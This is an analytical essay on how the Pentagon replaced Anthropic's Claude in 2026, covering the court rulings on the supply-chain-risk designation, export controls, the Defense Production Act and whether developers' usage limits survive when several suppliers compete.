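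A trial of that size can detect a serious failure but not a modest decline. If 15 of the 25 had preferred a new model, the share of all heavy users who preferred it could plausibly have been from about 40 to 80 per cent. Preference is also a poor guide to accuracy, which matters more in targeting.

On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon narrowly missed its deadline, which fell in late August, six months after Trump's order. Saunders's estimate was too pessimistic for most of this work. OpenAI and xAI had a head start because both had reached classified agreements in February, and Palantir may have been able to change the model without recertifying the whole of Maven. The Pentagon may also have shortened its checks. If it did, moving quickly meant less testing,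 a drawback that would not appear in any budget.

Michael's figure is hard to interpret because he did not explain what it was 90 per cent of. If, for example, 90 of 100 systems each needed two weeks of staff time to move and the other 10 each needed 40 weeks, moving the 90 easier ones would take 180 of the 580 weeks required. The Pentagon could then truthfully report that 90 per cent of its systems had moved when more than two-thirds of the work remained.

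The appeals court's ruling of 25 September gave staff less reason to wait for Claude's return. On 11 October Palantir's Shyam Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact. He named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). People building applications on the platform choose among them.

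### Whether the work got worse

Nobody has published a measurement of the change's cost or its effect on the work. The most favourable accounts come from Michael, who ordered much of the change, and Sankar, whose company carried out part of it. Sankar has reason to please his customer and to promote the ability to switch models, which he said was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

Michael's report that Maven users liked ChatGPT better than Claude may also reflect the age of the models they compared. He was talking about newer versions of ChatGPT, and the Pentagon had presumably stopped taking new versions of Claude after February. Users might have been just as pleased with a recent Claude.

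The evidence for scepticism is also thin. In late October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that the Pentagon was reportedly struggling to remove it from critical systems. They are right that the quality of the replacement is unproven. But the two news reports they link to for the struggle date from March, before most of the work had moved, so those reports cannot show that the struggle lasted into the autumn.

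The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in May, two months into the ban. Mythos was said to be unusually capable in cyber operations, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that it was not yet publicly available. Michael expected rivals to produce similar capabilities within a month or two. The agency's apparent choice suggests that there was no good substitute for some specialised work at the time, though there were several for summarising reports.

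### A slower change on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for sensitive but unclassified work, also indicates how long it takes to add a supplier. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow, but the dispute ended the plan for Claude. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

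The Pentagon had announced in February that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, so a willing supplier took more than six months to reach a network less secret than Maven's. According to Michael, Maven's classified work moved faster. Urgency probably explains the difference, since GenAI.mil already had a working model and Maven was about to lose its own. How quickly a military can switch developers therefore depends partly on how many engineers it will take off other jobs.

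Officials gave Vincent mixed accounts of the GenAI.mil portal in September. One used it for everything possible and had told staff not to bring any product to a meeting without running it through AI at least once. Another, who found Claude at home far quicker than anything available at work, warned against overselling the Pentagon's progress. GenAI.mil never offered Claude, so these remarks don't show the effect of Claude's removal, though they are sometimes read that way. The second official mostly complained about missing features, which a better model would not supply.

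In May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months and sent it "tens of millions of prompts". If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user sent about 3 to 14 prompts a month. Many people had evidently tried the portal, but the typical user did not depend on it.

### The terms that rivals accepted

The Pentagon had begun to line up replacements before it broke with Anthropic. By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed that the safeguards for ordinary users would not apply to their unclassified military work, and the Pentagon was insisting on a contract term allowing any lawful use in classified work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the three were still debating internally what to accept. News broke on 23 February that xAI had agreed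 to put Grok on classified systems, and Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day. The timing may be a coincidence, but a buyer's threat to leave is more convincing when it has another supplier.

OpenAI signed at the end of that week and published part of its contract. Under it, the Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, but the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic had wanted a limit that applied whether or not any such rule existed. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it, though OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the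 contract's limits. After the public criticism in early March, the two sides added the more explicit limit on domestic surveillance.

Something like Anthropic's two limits survived in OpenAI's contract, but in a weaker form that depends more on the government's own rules. OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements made up for this, because it would run the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep cleared employees involved. The disputed document on "Mission Models" that The Intercept obtained casts some doubt on how strict those safeguards will be, because it contains a request for models that decline fewer military tasks. So much of the contract is blacked out that outsiders cannot compare its limits line by line with Anthropic's.

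Google's classified agreement followed in late April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose what, if anything, it was paying them.

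In a letter to Hegseth in July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details beyond the lawful-use standard. Warren (2026) requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If a rival got a limit that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, developers can still win restrictions, at least when they negotiate quietly. If all eight agreements have the same terms, with no limits beyond the law, Michael has achieved the uniformity he wanted.

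### How a refusal weakens as suppliers multiply

A developer's limit keeps the military from a use only if every other capable supplier refuses it too. Let r be the chance that any one supplier refuses, and n the number of suppliers. If each decides independently, the chance that all of them refuse is

rⁿ

Suppose r, the probability that each supplier refuses, is 0.8. With one supplier, the military has an 80 per cent chance of going without. With four, the chance falls to 41 per cent (0.8⁴), and with seven it falls to 21 per cent. For the chance to stay at 80 per cent with four suppliers, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 95 per cent.

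The May list overstates how many independent choices the Pentagon has. Michael himself described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. Sankar listed four developers as successors, so the figure for four is probably the most relevant.

However, real refusals are not independent. Developers hire from the same small pool of researchers, read the same law and face similar public criticism, so whatever leads one to refuse may well lead others to. Suppose each of four developers has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, whether they decide together or alone. If they always decide alone, the chance that all four refuse is about 41 per cent. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they follow a common decision, and they otherwise decide alone, it rises to about 60 per cent (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 41).

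Money and fear, by contrast, make other suppliers less likely to refuse once one has done so. The next supplier can win the first one's business by agreeing, and may expect punishment for refusing. If the first of four suppliers refuses with a probability of 0.8, but the way it is treated lowers the probability to 0.5 for each of the others, the chance that all four refuse is only 10 per cent.

| Suppliers | Independent decisions | 50% chance of a common decision | First refusal punished |
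|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 60% | 10% |
| 7 | 21% | 50% | 1% |

The events of February seem to fit the last column best. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal, just after seeing the possible consequences of refusing. But it had been negotiating for weeks and might have signed anyway.

Open models undermine developers' refusals even more. A military that has downloaded Nemotron does not need to ask Nvidia before each new use. Nvidia's r is effectively zero for any task the model can do well enough, and so is the chance that everyone refuses. Nvidia may have trained the model to decline some requests, but a military with the weights can retrain it. Developers' limits would then matter mainly for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

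### Common standards and law

Adding suppliers would not weaken a common standard if every capable supplier joined it. Suppose three of four suppliers bind themselves to refuse, and the fourth decides independently, with a probability of refusal, r, of 0.8. The chance that all four refuse is then 80 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if each decides independently with the same r. If the fourth is a company founded to serve the military, with r at 0.2, the chance falls to 20 per cent. A standard is only about as strong as the least reluctant capable supplier outside it, and the Pentagon would have good reason to look for such a supplier.

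A military refused by one developer would probably find another. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, writes that small defence AI companies reported a rush of interest after the break with Anthropic, including calls from generals and combatant commanders. The head of Smack Technologies, which has 19 people, said that officials wanted demonstrations and asked how to move faster. A company of that size is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it may be able to supply a narrower system for the one use that larger firms have refused.

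Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued that if each supplier set its own limits, the Pentagon would face a "patchwork" and have to check each operation against five companies' different rules, as Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported. That is a real burden, especially if one operation uses several models. It is a reason to give all suppliers the same rules, but those rules could still forbid more than the law does. A single list of forbidden uses, written into every contract, would be as easy to follow as Michael's identical terms.

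A statute would be firmer than either. It would bind the Pentagon directly, so the number of suppliers would no longer matter, and a developer would not have to risk its business to uphold the limit. Officials could still break the law or read it narrowly. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. A lawful-use term therefore currently permits a good deal on both of Anthropic's subjects.

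### Restraint and veto after the removal

The removal of Claude counts against the hope that mutual dependence restrains the state. The Pentagon was using Claude in live operations when it moved against Anthropic, and other suppliers competed for the work. The Pentagon's dependence did lead it to phase Claude out over six months, and may explain why the National Security Agency was still using Mythos in May. But these concessions only delayed the end of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models and did not preserve the company's two limits.

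The removal also weakens the complaint that a supplier could veto lawful operations. If the Pentagon can move most of its classified work in a little over six months, a supplier's limits can obstruct it for about that long. Six months is long enough to matter in a war, so Michael was right to want a second supplier in place beforehand. He also rightly pointed out that the Pentagon would have been just as badly placed if its only model had fallen behind the frontier. Having several suppliers solves both problems without the need to punish any of them.

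Palantir's CTO, Sankar, said in an interview that since the dispute the company has worked on letting customers swap one model for another safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). Palantir still works with Anthropic. The ability to swap models makes each developer easier to replace, but it also gives customers who rely on Palantir's tools to switch another reason to stay with Palantir. The Pentagon may have reduced its hold-up problem with developers partly by increasing its hold-up problem with Palantir.

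Both cases come from a country with several leading developers, most of them willing to take the work. France could not replace Mistral with another domestic company of the same standing. The Pentagon has never faced a refusal by all its suppliers at once, or lost a developer years ahead of the others. The National Security Agency's interest in Mythos suggests that a wide lead would make a developer much harder to replace.

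The Pentagon could settle much of the argument about performance with a fairly cheap test. It could take tasks that staff gave Claude before March, run them on the replacement models, and have analysts compare the old and new answers without knowing which model produced each. About 200 comparisons, or eight for each of the 25 power users, would usually be enough to tell a 60–40 preference from an even split. More would be better, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The analysts could also score accuracy where the right answer is now known.

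To find out whether a developer's limits on use survive, outsiders would need the text of the May agreements and a record of requests that one supplier refused and another then carried out. The record would also have to include cases where officials chose a supplier because another had ruled out the intended use. Otherwise, a short list could mean either that suppliers refuse very little or that officials take requests elsewhere when they know a supplier will refuse.

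## How far can the government compel a developer?

When a developer refuses a government's terms, the government's mildest response is to buy from someone else. It can also bar the developer from other firms' defence work, stop its sales abroad, press it privately to hold back research, or order it to supply its products. The US government used or threatened each of these in 2026, mostly against Anthropic. American law gives the government wide freedom over its own purchases and much less power over a company's other business, but a measure can do a lot of damage before a court rules on it.

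### Refusing to buy

The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Nobody challenged that principle in 2026. When Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, she wrote that the Pentagon need not use Claude and could move to other providers.

The Constitution limits the government's reasons for dropping a contractor. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended some free-speech protection to government contractors, so an agency generally may not drop one for criticising it unless the agency's needs as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would break this rule. The lawyer would not answer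 yes or no, according to her final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

President Trump's order of 27 February also covered agencies with no national security role. The government's personnel office immediately blocked Claude, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories issued stop-work orders. Lin found that every agency in the lawsuit that had started carrying out the order had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

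The judge did not accept Anthropic's separate claim that the President had no power to give such an order. In her view, the order was unlawful because it punished speech and gave the company no chance to respond. If a president heard a developer's side and then told agencies to drop it for a neutral reason, that order would be much harder to challenge.

### Designation as a supply-chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. The older is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which an essay in Lawfare traces to a foreign intelligence service's breach of classified Pentagon networks through malware on a USB drive. The other is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the defence secretary exclude a supplier from certain technology contracts and subcontracts, but he must first find in writing that this is necessary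 to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Neither statute lets Hegseth tell contractors what to buy for their other work. He did so anyway on 27 February, when he announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this, but Hegseth never withdrew the ban and the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by giving no future contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already suggested that contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic. The announcement therefore had some effect in the 27 days before Lin suspended it.

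Debarment, the government's ordinary procedure for excluding a supplier, gives the company notice and a hearing. Contractors generally may not give a debarred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000. Lin thought this procedure could have dealt with the Pentagon's concern about subcontractors. However, the subcontracting rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and the ordinary version of Claude may well be one. The Pentagon so had some reason to want a stronger tool, though it did not give this reason when it made the designation.

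### Why the two courts disagreed

Both courts reviewed decisions that Hegseth made on the same day, and both looked closely at Emil Michael's memorandum.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
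| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because Anthropic objected later and lost |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the wording of the statutes, so both can be right about the statute they applied. Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, and an openly stated contract limit does not resemble one. The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a more broadly worded statute. They reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that it had more than once refused tasks for government users, and that this counts as manipulating a product to deny its use. As Bot Mutiny reports, they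 assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The majority's reading covers many products, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The main remaining limit is the requirement to consider milder measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. Lin applied a similar requirement and found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any alternative. Hegseth had sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation that section 3252 requires. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating with the company.

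The judges also disagreed about future versions of Claude. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so a future version could not create an emergency. The majority answered that the military cannot rely on models that remain "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

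Testing can miss rare faults. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, a test with 500 randomly chosen requests has about a 61 per cent chance of finding no refusals (0.999⁵⁰⁰). But this is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. The majority's concern is a good reason to test more and keep a second supplier ready, but a weaker reason to single out one company.

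The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasons for finding that those arguments did not cause the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Dario Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon excluded the company only after it had finally refused the any-lawful-use term.

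Lin first noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's limits for two years. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Both timelines are accurate. Anthropic made its final refusal in a public statement, so timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the Pentagon. The memorandum is better evidence, but it lists both, and most likely both mattered. The burden of proof therefore matters. Lin held that once Anthropic had shown its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The majority found no causal link at all, so it did not have to consider mixed motives.

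The courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. The majority reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and the order to contractors. A refused contract term may explain why the Pentagon removed Claude, but not why the federal housing finance agency had to do the same.

The government's arguments were hard to reconcile. In California it said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and Lin inferred that signing would not have protected the company. In Washington the government won because Anthropic had refused to sign. A signature would have done little to reassure the Pentagon if it feared sabotage. If it mainly wanted the contract term, it is harder to see why it needed a law about sabotage to get it.

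On the question of notice, the majority relied on what happened after the exclusion. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, and the company replied. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution. The majority held that a company that had already objected and lost could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. Five weeks earlier, the same appeals court had ruled that Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, was entitled to notice before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. Lin had relied on that ruling.

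Joel Thayer, whose brief supported the Pentagon, accepted Lin's point that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security." But he thought she gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand of a supplier it relies on.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson, the third member of the Washington panel, thought that section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. She argued that because "manipulate" appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it means a deliberately subversive and deceptive act. In her view, the law was not meant to punish a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Because this was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, she did not address the free-speech claim.

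Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "adversary", and a defender of the majority could argue that this suggests it wanted a broader law. Henderson's reading also fits the change, since a disloyal employee or a hacker who exploits a careless supplier could sabotage a product without being an enemy of the United States. Bot Mutiny also quotes her as saying that, under the ruling, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

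Anthropic's petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, still pending on 20 November, needs votes from a majority of the court's active judges. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements about the law describe different threats. Even if the court grants a rehearing, the exclusion will probably stay in force in the meantime unless the court also suspends it. The government has separately appealed Lin's March injunction to the federal appeals court in San Francisco, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

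### The export-control letter of June 2026

Export controls can hurt a developer much more than losing military contracts. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before exporting a product. It can do this by writing to a single company, without issuing a public rule, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China. Unlike Hegseth, the department does not have to show that milder measures would fail. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Act from the general law on reviewing agency decisions. Lin relied partly on that law when she set aside the designation. A company can probably still bring a constitutional claim.

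An export-control letter dated 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. The government rescinded the letter after 18 days.

A rule about exports can end up cutting off Americans. One probable reason is that export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A developer that sells over the internet often does not know its users' citizenship, and many of its own engineers may be foreign. If the penalties are severe and the rule's limits are unclear, the developer's safest response is to switch the model off for everyone.

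A developer could challenge the use of export law against an online model in court. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated running software for a remote customer as a service, because the customer never receives the software. The developer could therefore argue that answering a foreigner's question does not export the model. But a lawsuit over the June letter might have taken about as long as the letter lasted. Anthropic's first injunction in March came 17 days after it sued, which was fast.

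The more practical limit is that a worldwide shutdown hurts American businesses and allied governments as well as the developer, so a government would find it hard to keep one going for months. But it can repeat a short shutdown, and a developer that has lost its best products for 18 days will take the next letter seriously.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A request from a security agency has no legal force of its own. It matters because of what the government might do if the company refuses.

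In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The two companies had already told the government about encryption weaknesses they had found.

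The companies replied publicly on 5 December, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. So the NSA seems to have got some of the secrecy it wanted but no promise to stop. The companies might have taken the same precautions without being asked, since they had reported the weaknesses themselves.

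The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that US officials publicly urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". This is consistent with a serious problem that defenders have time to fix. The NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking foreign ones, also conflict. A pause would give defenders time to repair their systems and the agency longer to use the weaknesses against others.

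Federal law gives the NSA no general power to stop private mathematical research, but the government can classify work it pays for, put a secrecy order on a patent application, and control some exports of technical data. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even when private citizens do the work.

The agency has been in this position before. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break export law. The following year the government put a secrecy order on a computer scientist's encryption device, but lifted it after protests. The agency and researchers eventually settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication. The system had little lasting effect because researchers abroad and in industry kept publishing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes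 a similar argument about AI in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it into silence. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin cited in Anthropic's favour. The rule is hard to apply when nobody states a threat. By December, both companies had seen the government exclude one developer from defence work and issue a letter that took its best models offline, so the NSA had little need to mention consequences.

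### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the most forceful of these instruments, because it can force an unwilling company to supply the government. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to move its orders up a supplier's queue. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

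Presidents have also used the Act outside the defence industry. Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, and Biden used a different part of it in 2023 to require reports from companies training very large AI models. In January 2025, Trump revoked the order containing that requirement.

In February 2026, Hegseth only threatened to use the Act to get Claude without Anthropic's two limits. The threat could have meant two things, and the Act supports one much better than the other.

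He might have wanted the existing Claude Gov under a contract without the limits. Anthropic already made that product, so the Pentagon could have argued that it was simply ordering more of it. The rules under the Act forbid suppliers from giving the government worse terms than comparable customers, but they let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The Act does not settle whether a usage policy is one of those terms. Anthropic could have argued that it is, and the government could have replied that the rule concerns matters such as price and payment.

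Or he might have wanted Anthropic to train a version of Claude that would not refuse. That is closer to ordering a new product, and suppliers can generally decline such orders. Anthropic could also have argued that choosing how a model answers is a form of speech, which the government may not dictate. This argument is untested for a model that the military uses in private.

The Act also has limits that no court could remove. It expressly excludes contracts of employment, so the government could order Anthropic to deliver a model but could not use the Act to make its researchers stay and build the next one. Congress also let the Act's power to take over a company's property lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without relying on any statute, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

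The threat was therefore strongest for a model that already existed. An order under the Act might have been enough if the military needed only the February version of Claude for a short war. But to get the best model every few months, the military would have depended on the goodwill of people it had just coerced.

Trump and Hegseth came close to compelling Anthropic without using the Act. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Neither cited a law that required the company to keep working. Amodei had already offered to help, so nobody had to establish whether such a law existed.

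### What a developer can do in return

A developer cannot sanction a government, but it can sue, appeal to the public, rely on other customers and make its knowledge hard to replace.

Anthropic's lawsuit in California won quick and broad relief, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the company's separate petition. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Courts are therefore most useful to a developer when the government acts beyond military procurement. They also seldom make the government compensate companies for lost sales, so a developer that eventually wins still bears most of the losses from the delay.

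The Pentagon won the case in Washington despite plentiful public support for Anthropic. Fifteen outside groups, including Catholic theologians and 149 former judges, filed briefs supporting the company, while one person filed for the Pentagon. Public opinion may matter more to politicians than to judges, but no public campaign made Hegseth withdraw the designation.

Anthropic's other customers gave it more protection. It told the courts that the measures could cost it billions of dollars, but most of its business had nothing to do with defence. On 19 November it raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Investors evidently did not expect the exclusion to ruin the company. Other customers protect a developer against a purchasing ban, but much less against an export letter,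 which also affects sales to them.

A developer's knowledge may be its most effective counterweight to government compulsion. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. The government was seeking help from a company that the Pentagon still officially designated a risk to national security, and Lin cited this as evidence that the stated fear was not genuine.

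Anthropic gained from the offer without refusing anyone anything. Using knowledge as a threat would be much riskier. A developer that kept a dangerous software flaw secret to improve its bargaining position would endanger the public and give the government its best argument yet for taking control.

### Speed and endurance

The government can hurt a developer faster than the developer can hurt the government or get help from a court. Times in the table start from Trump's order of 27 February.

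| Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|
| First agencies cut off Claude | 0 |
| Lin suspends the measures before her | 27 |
| Lin's final ruling | 181 |
| Pentagon reports that 90 per cent of classified work has moved | 195 |
| D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion | 210 |

The delay affects whether resistance makes sense. Let a government measure cost a company c a week, and let p be the chance that a court stops it after T weeks. If the court never stops it, the company loses L in total. Resisting then has an expected cost of

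pcT + (1 − p)L

Suppose a company that resists loses 5 for each week it waits for the court (c), has an 80 per cent chance of winning (p), and loses 200 in total if the court rules against it (L). Giving in would lose it 60 in trust among its staff and customers. If the court takes four weeks, the expected loss from resisting is (0.8 × 5 × 4) + (0.2 × 200) = 56, so the company should fight. If the court takes 26 weeks, the expected loss is (0.8 × 5 × 26) + (0.2 × 200) = 144, and the company should give in even though it would probably win. An early injunction can therefore matter more to a developer than the final judgment. For the same reason, an export letter that does most of its damage in the first three weeks is more coercive than a purchasing ban that a court may later uphold.

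How long Anthropic can hold out depends on which measure the government uses. It can probably survive exclusion from defence work for however long that lasts, because it earns so little from it, but it could not comfortably go a year without selling its best models. The Pentagon has shown that it can manage without Claude while other leading developers are willing to supply it. It would struggle to hold out if every leading developer refused, but in 2026 the others competed for the work.

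On balance, the government is stronger in a short dispute, and usually in a long one too against any single developer. The developer's position improves if its model is well ahead of the others, since the government then loses more each month it goes without the model. A wide lead would also make the government more tempted to invoke the Defense Production Act, because it could not buy an equivalent model from anyone else.

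## Does the relationship speed up an arms race between states?

A government that persuades or compels its AI developers to cooperate may still end up less safe if its rivals arm faster in response. Critics expect this, partly because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, officials and firms both cite a race with China to resist regulation. Supporters reply that China would race whatever the Pentagon did. A century-old model of arms races helps show where AI developers could make a difference.

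### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for the arms x and y of two hostile states:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is the speed at which a state's arms grow. A state adds arms in reaction to its rival's (k), cuts back as its own arms become a burden (a), and adds a fixed amount because of grievances that have nothing to do with arms (g). The letters l, b and h do the same for the rival. If the two states are alike, each settles at

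g / (a − k)

as long as a is greater than k. If k is greater, each new weapon provokes more building than the burden discourages, and arms grow without limit.

AI developers could change two of these numbers. Private investors pay to train the models, so taxpayers do not bear the full cost of the capability the armed forces gain, which lowers a. Developers also restrict how their models are used, which leaves a state with fewer ways to respond to a rival's build-up and lowers k. The values in the table are illustrative.

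| Case | a | k | g | Where each state settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 10 |
| Private investment spares the treasury | 0.45 | 0.4 | 1 | 20 |
| Private investment spares it much more | 0.35 | 0.4 | 1 | No limit |
| Developers' limits weaken the reaction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Some private investment and some limits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1 | 10 |

Reducing *a* by 10% doubles the arms on both sides because *a* and *k* were already close. In the last row, the two effects cancel out, so dependence on developers does not necessarily speed up or slow down the race.

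The table changes the values for both states at once, but American investors save money only for the American government. If a falls to 0.45 in the United States alone, the United States settles at 13.8 and its rival at 13.1. If it falls to 0.35, they settle at 60 and 50, so the race still has a limit, though a very high one. If only American developers impose limits, cutting the American k to 0.3, the United States settles at 6.2 and its rival at 6.9. Both then have fewer arms than before, but the United States is slightly behind, which the Pentagon would not accept willingly.

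Judging by the model, any effect would also take years to appear. If the numbers are annual rates, two states that start at 10 and are heading for 20 reach only about 11 after two years and 14 after ten. The Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers date only from July 2025, so even a strong effect might not yet show up in military spending.

### What the equations leave out

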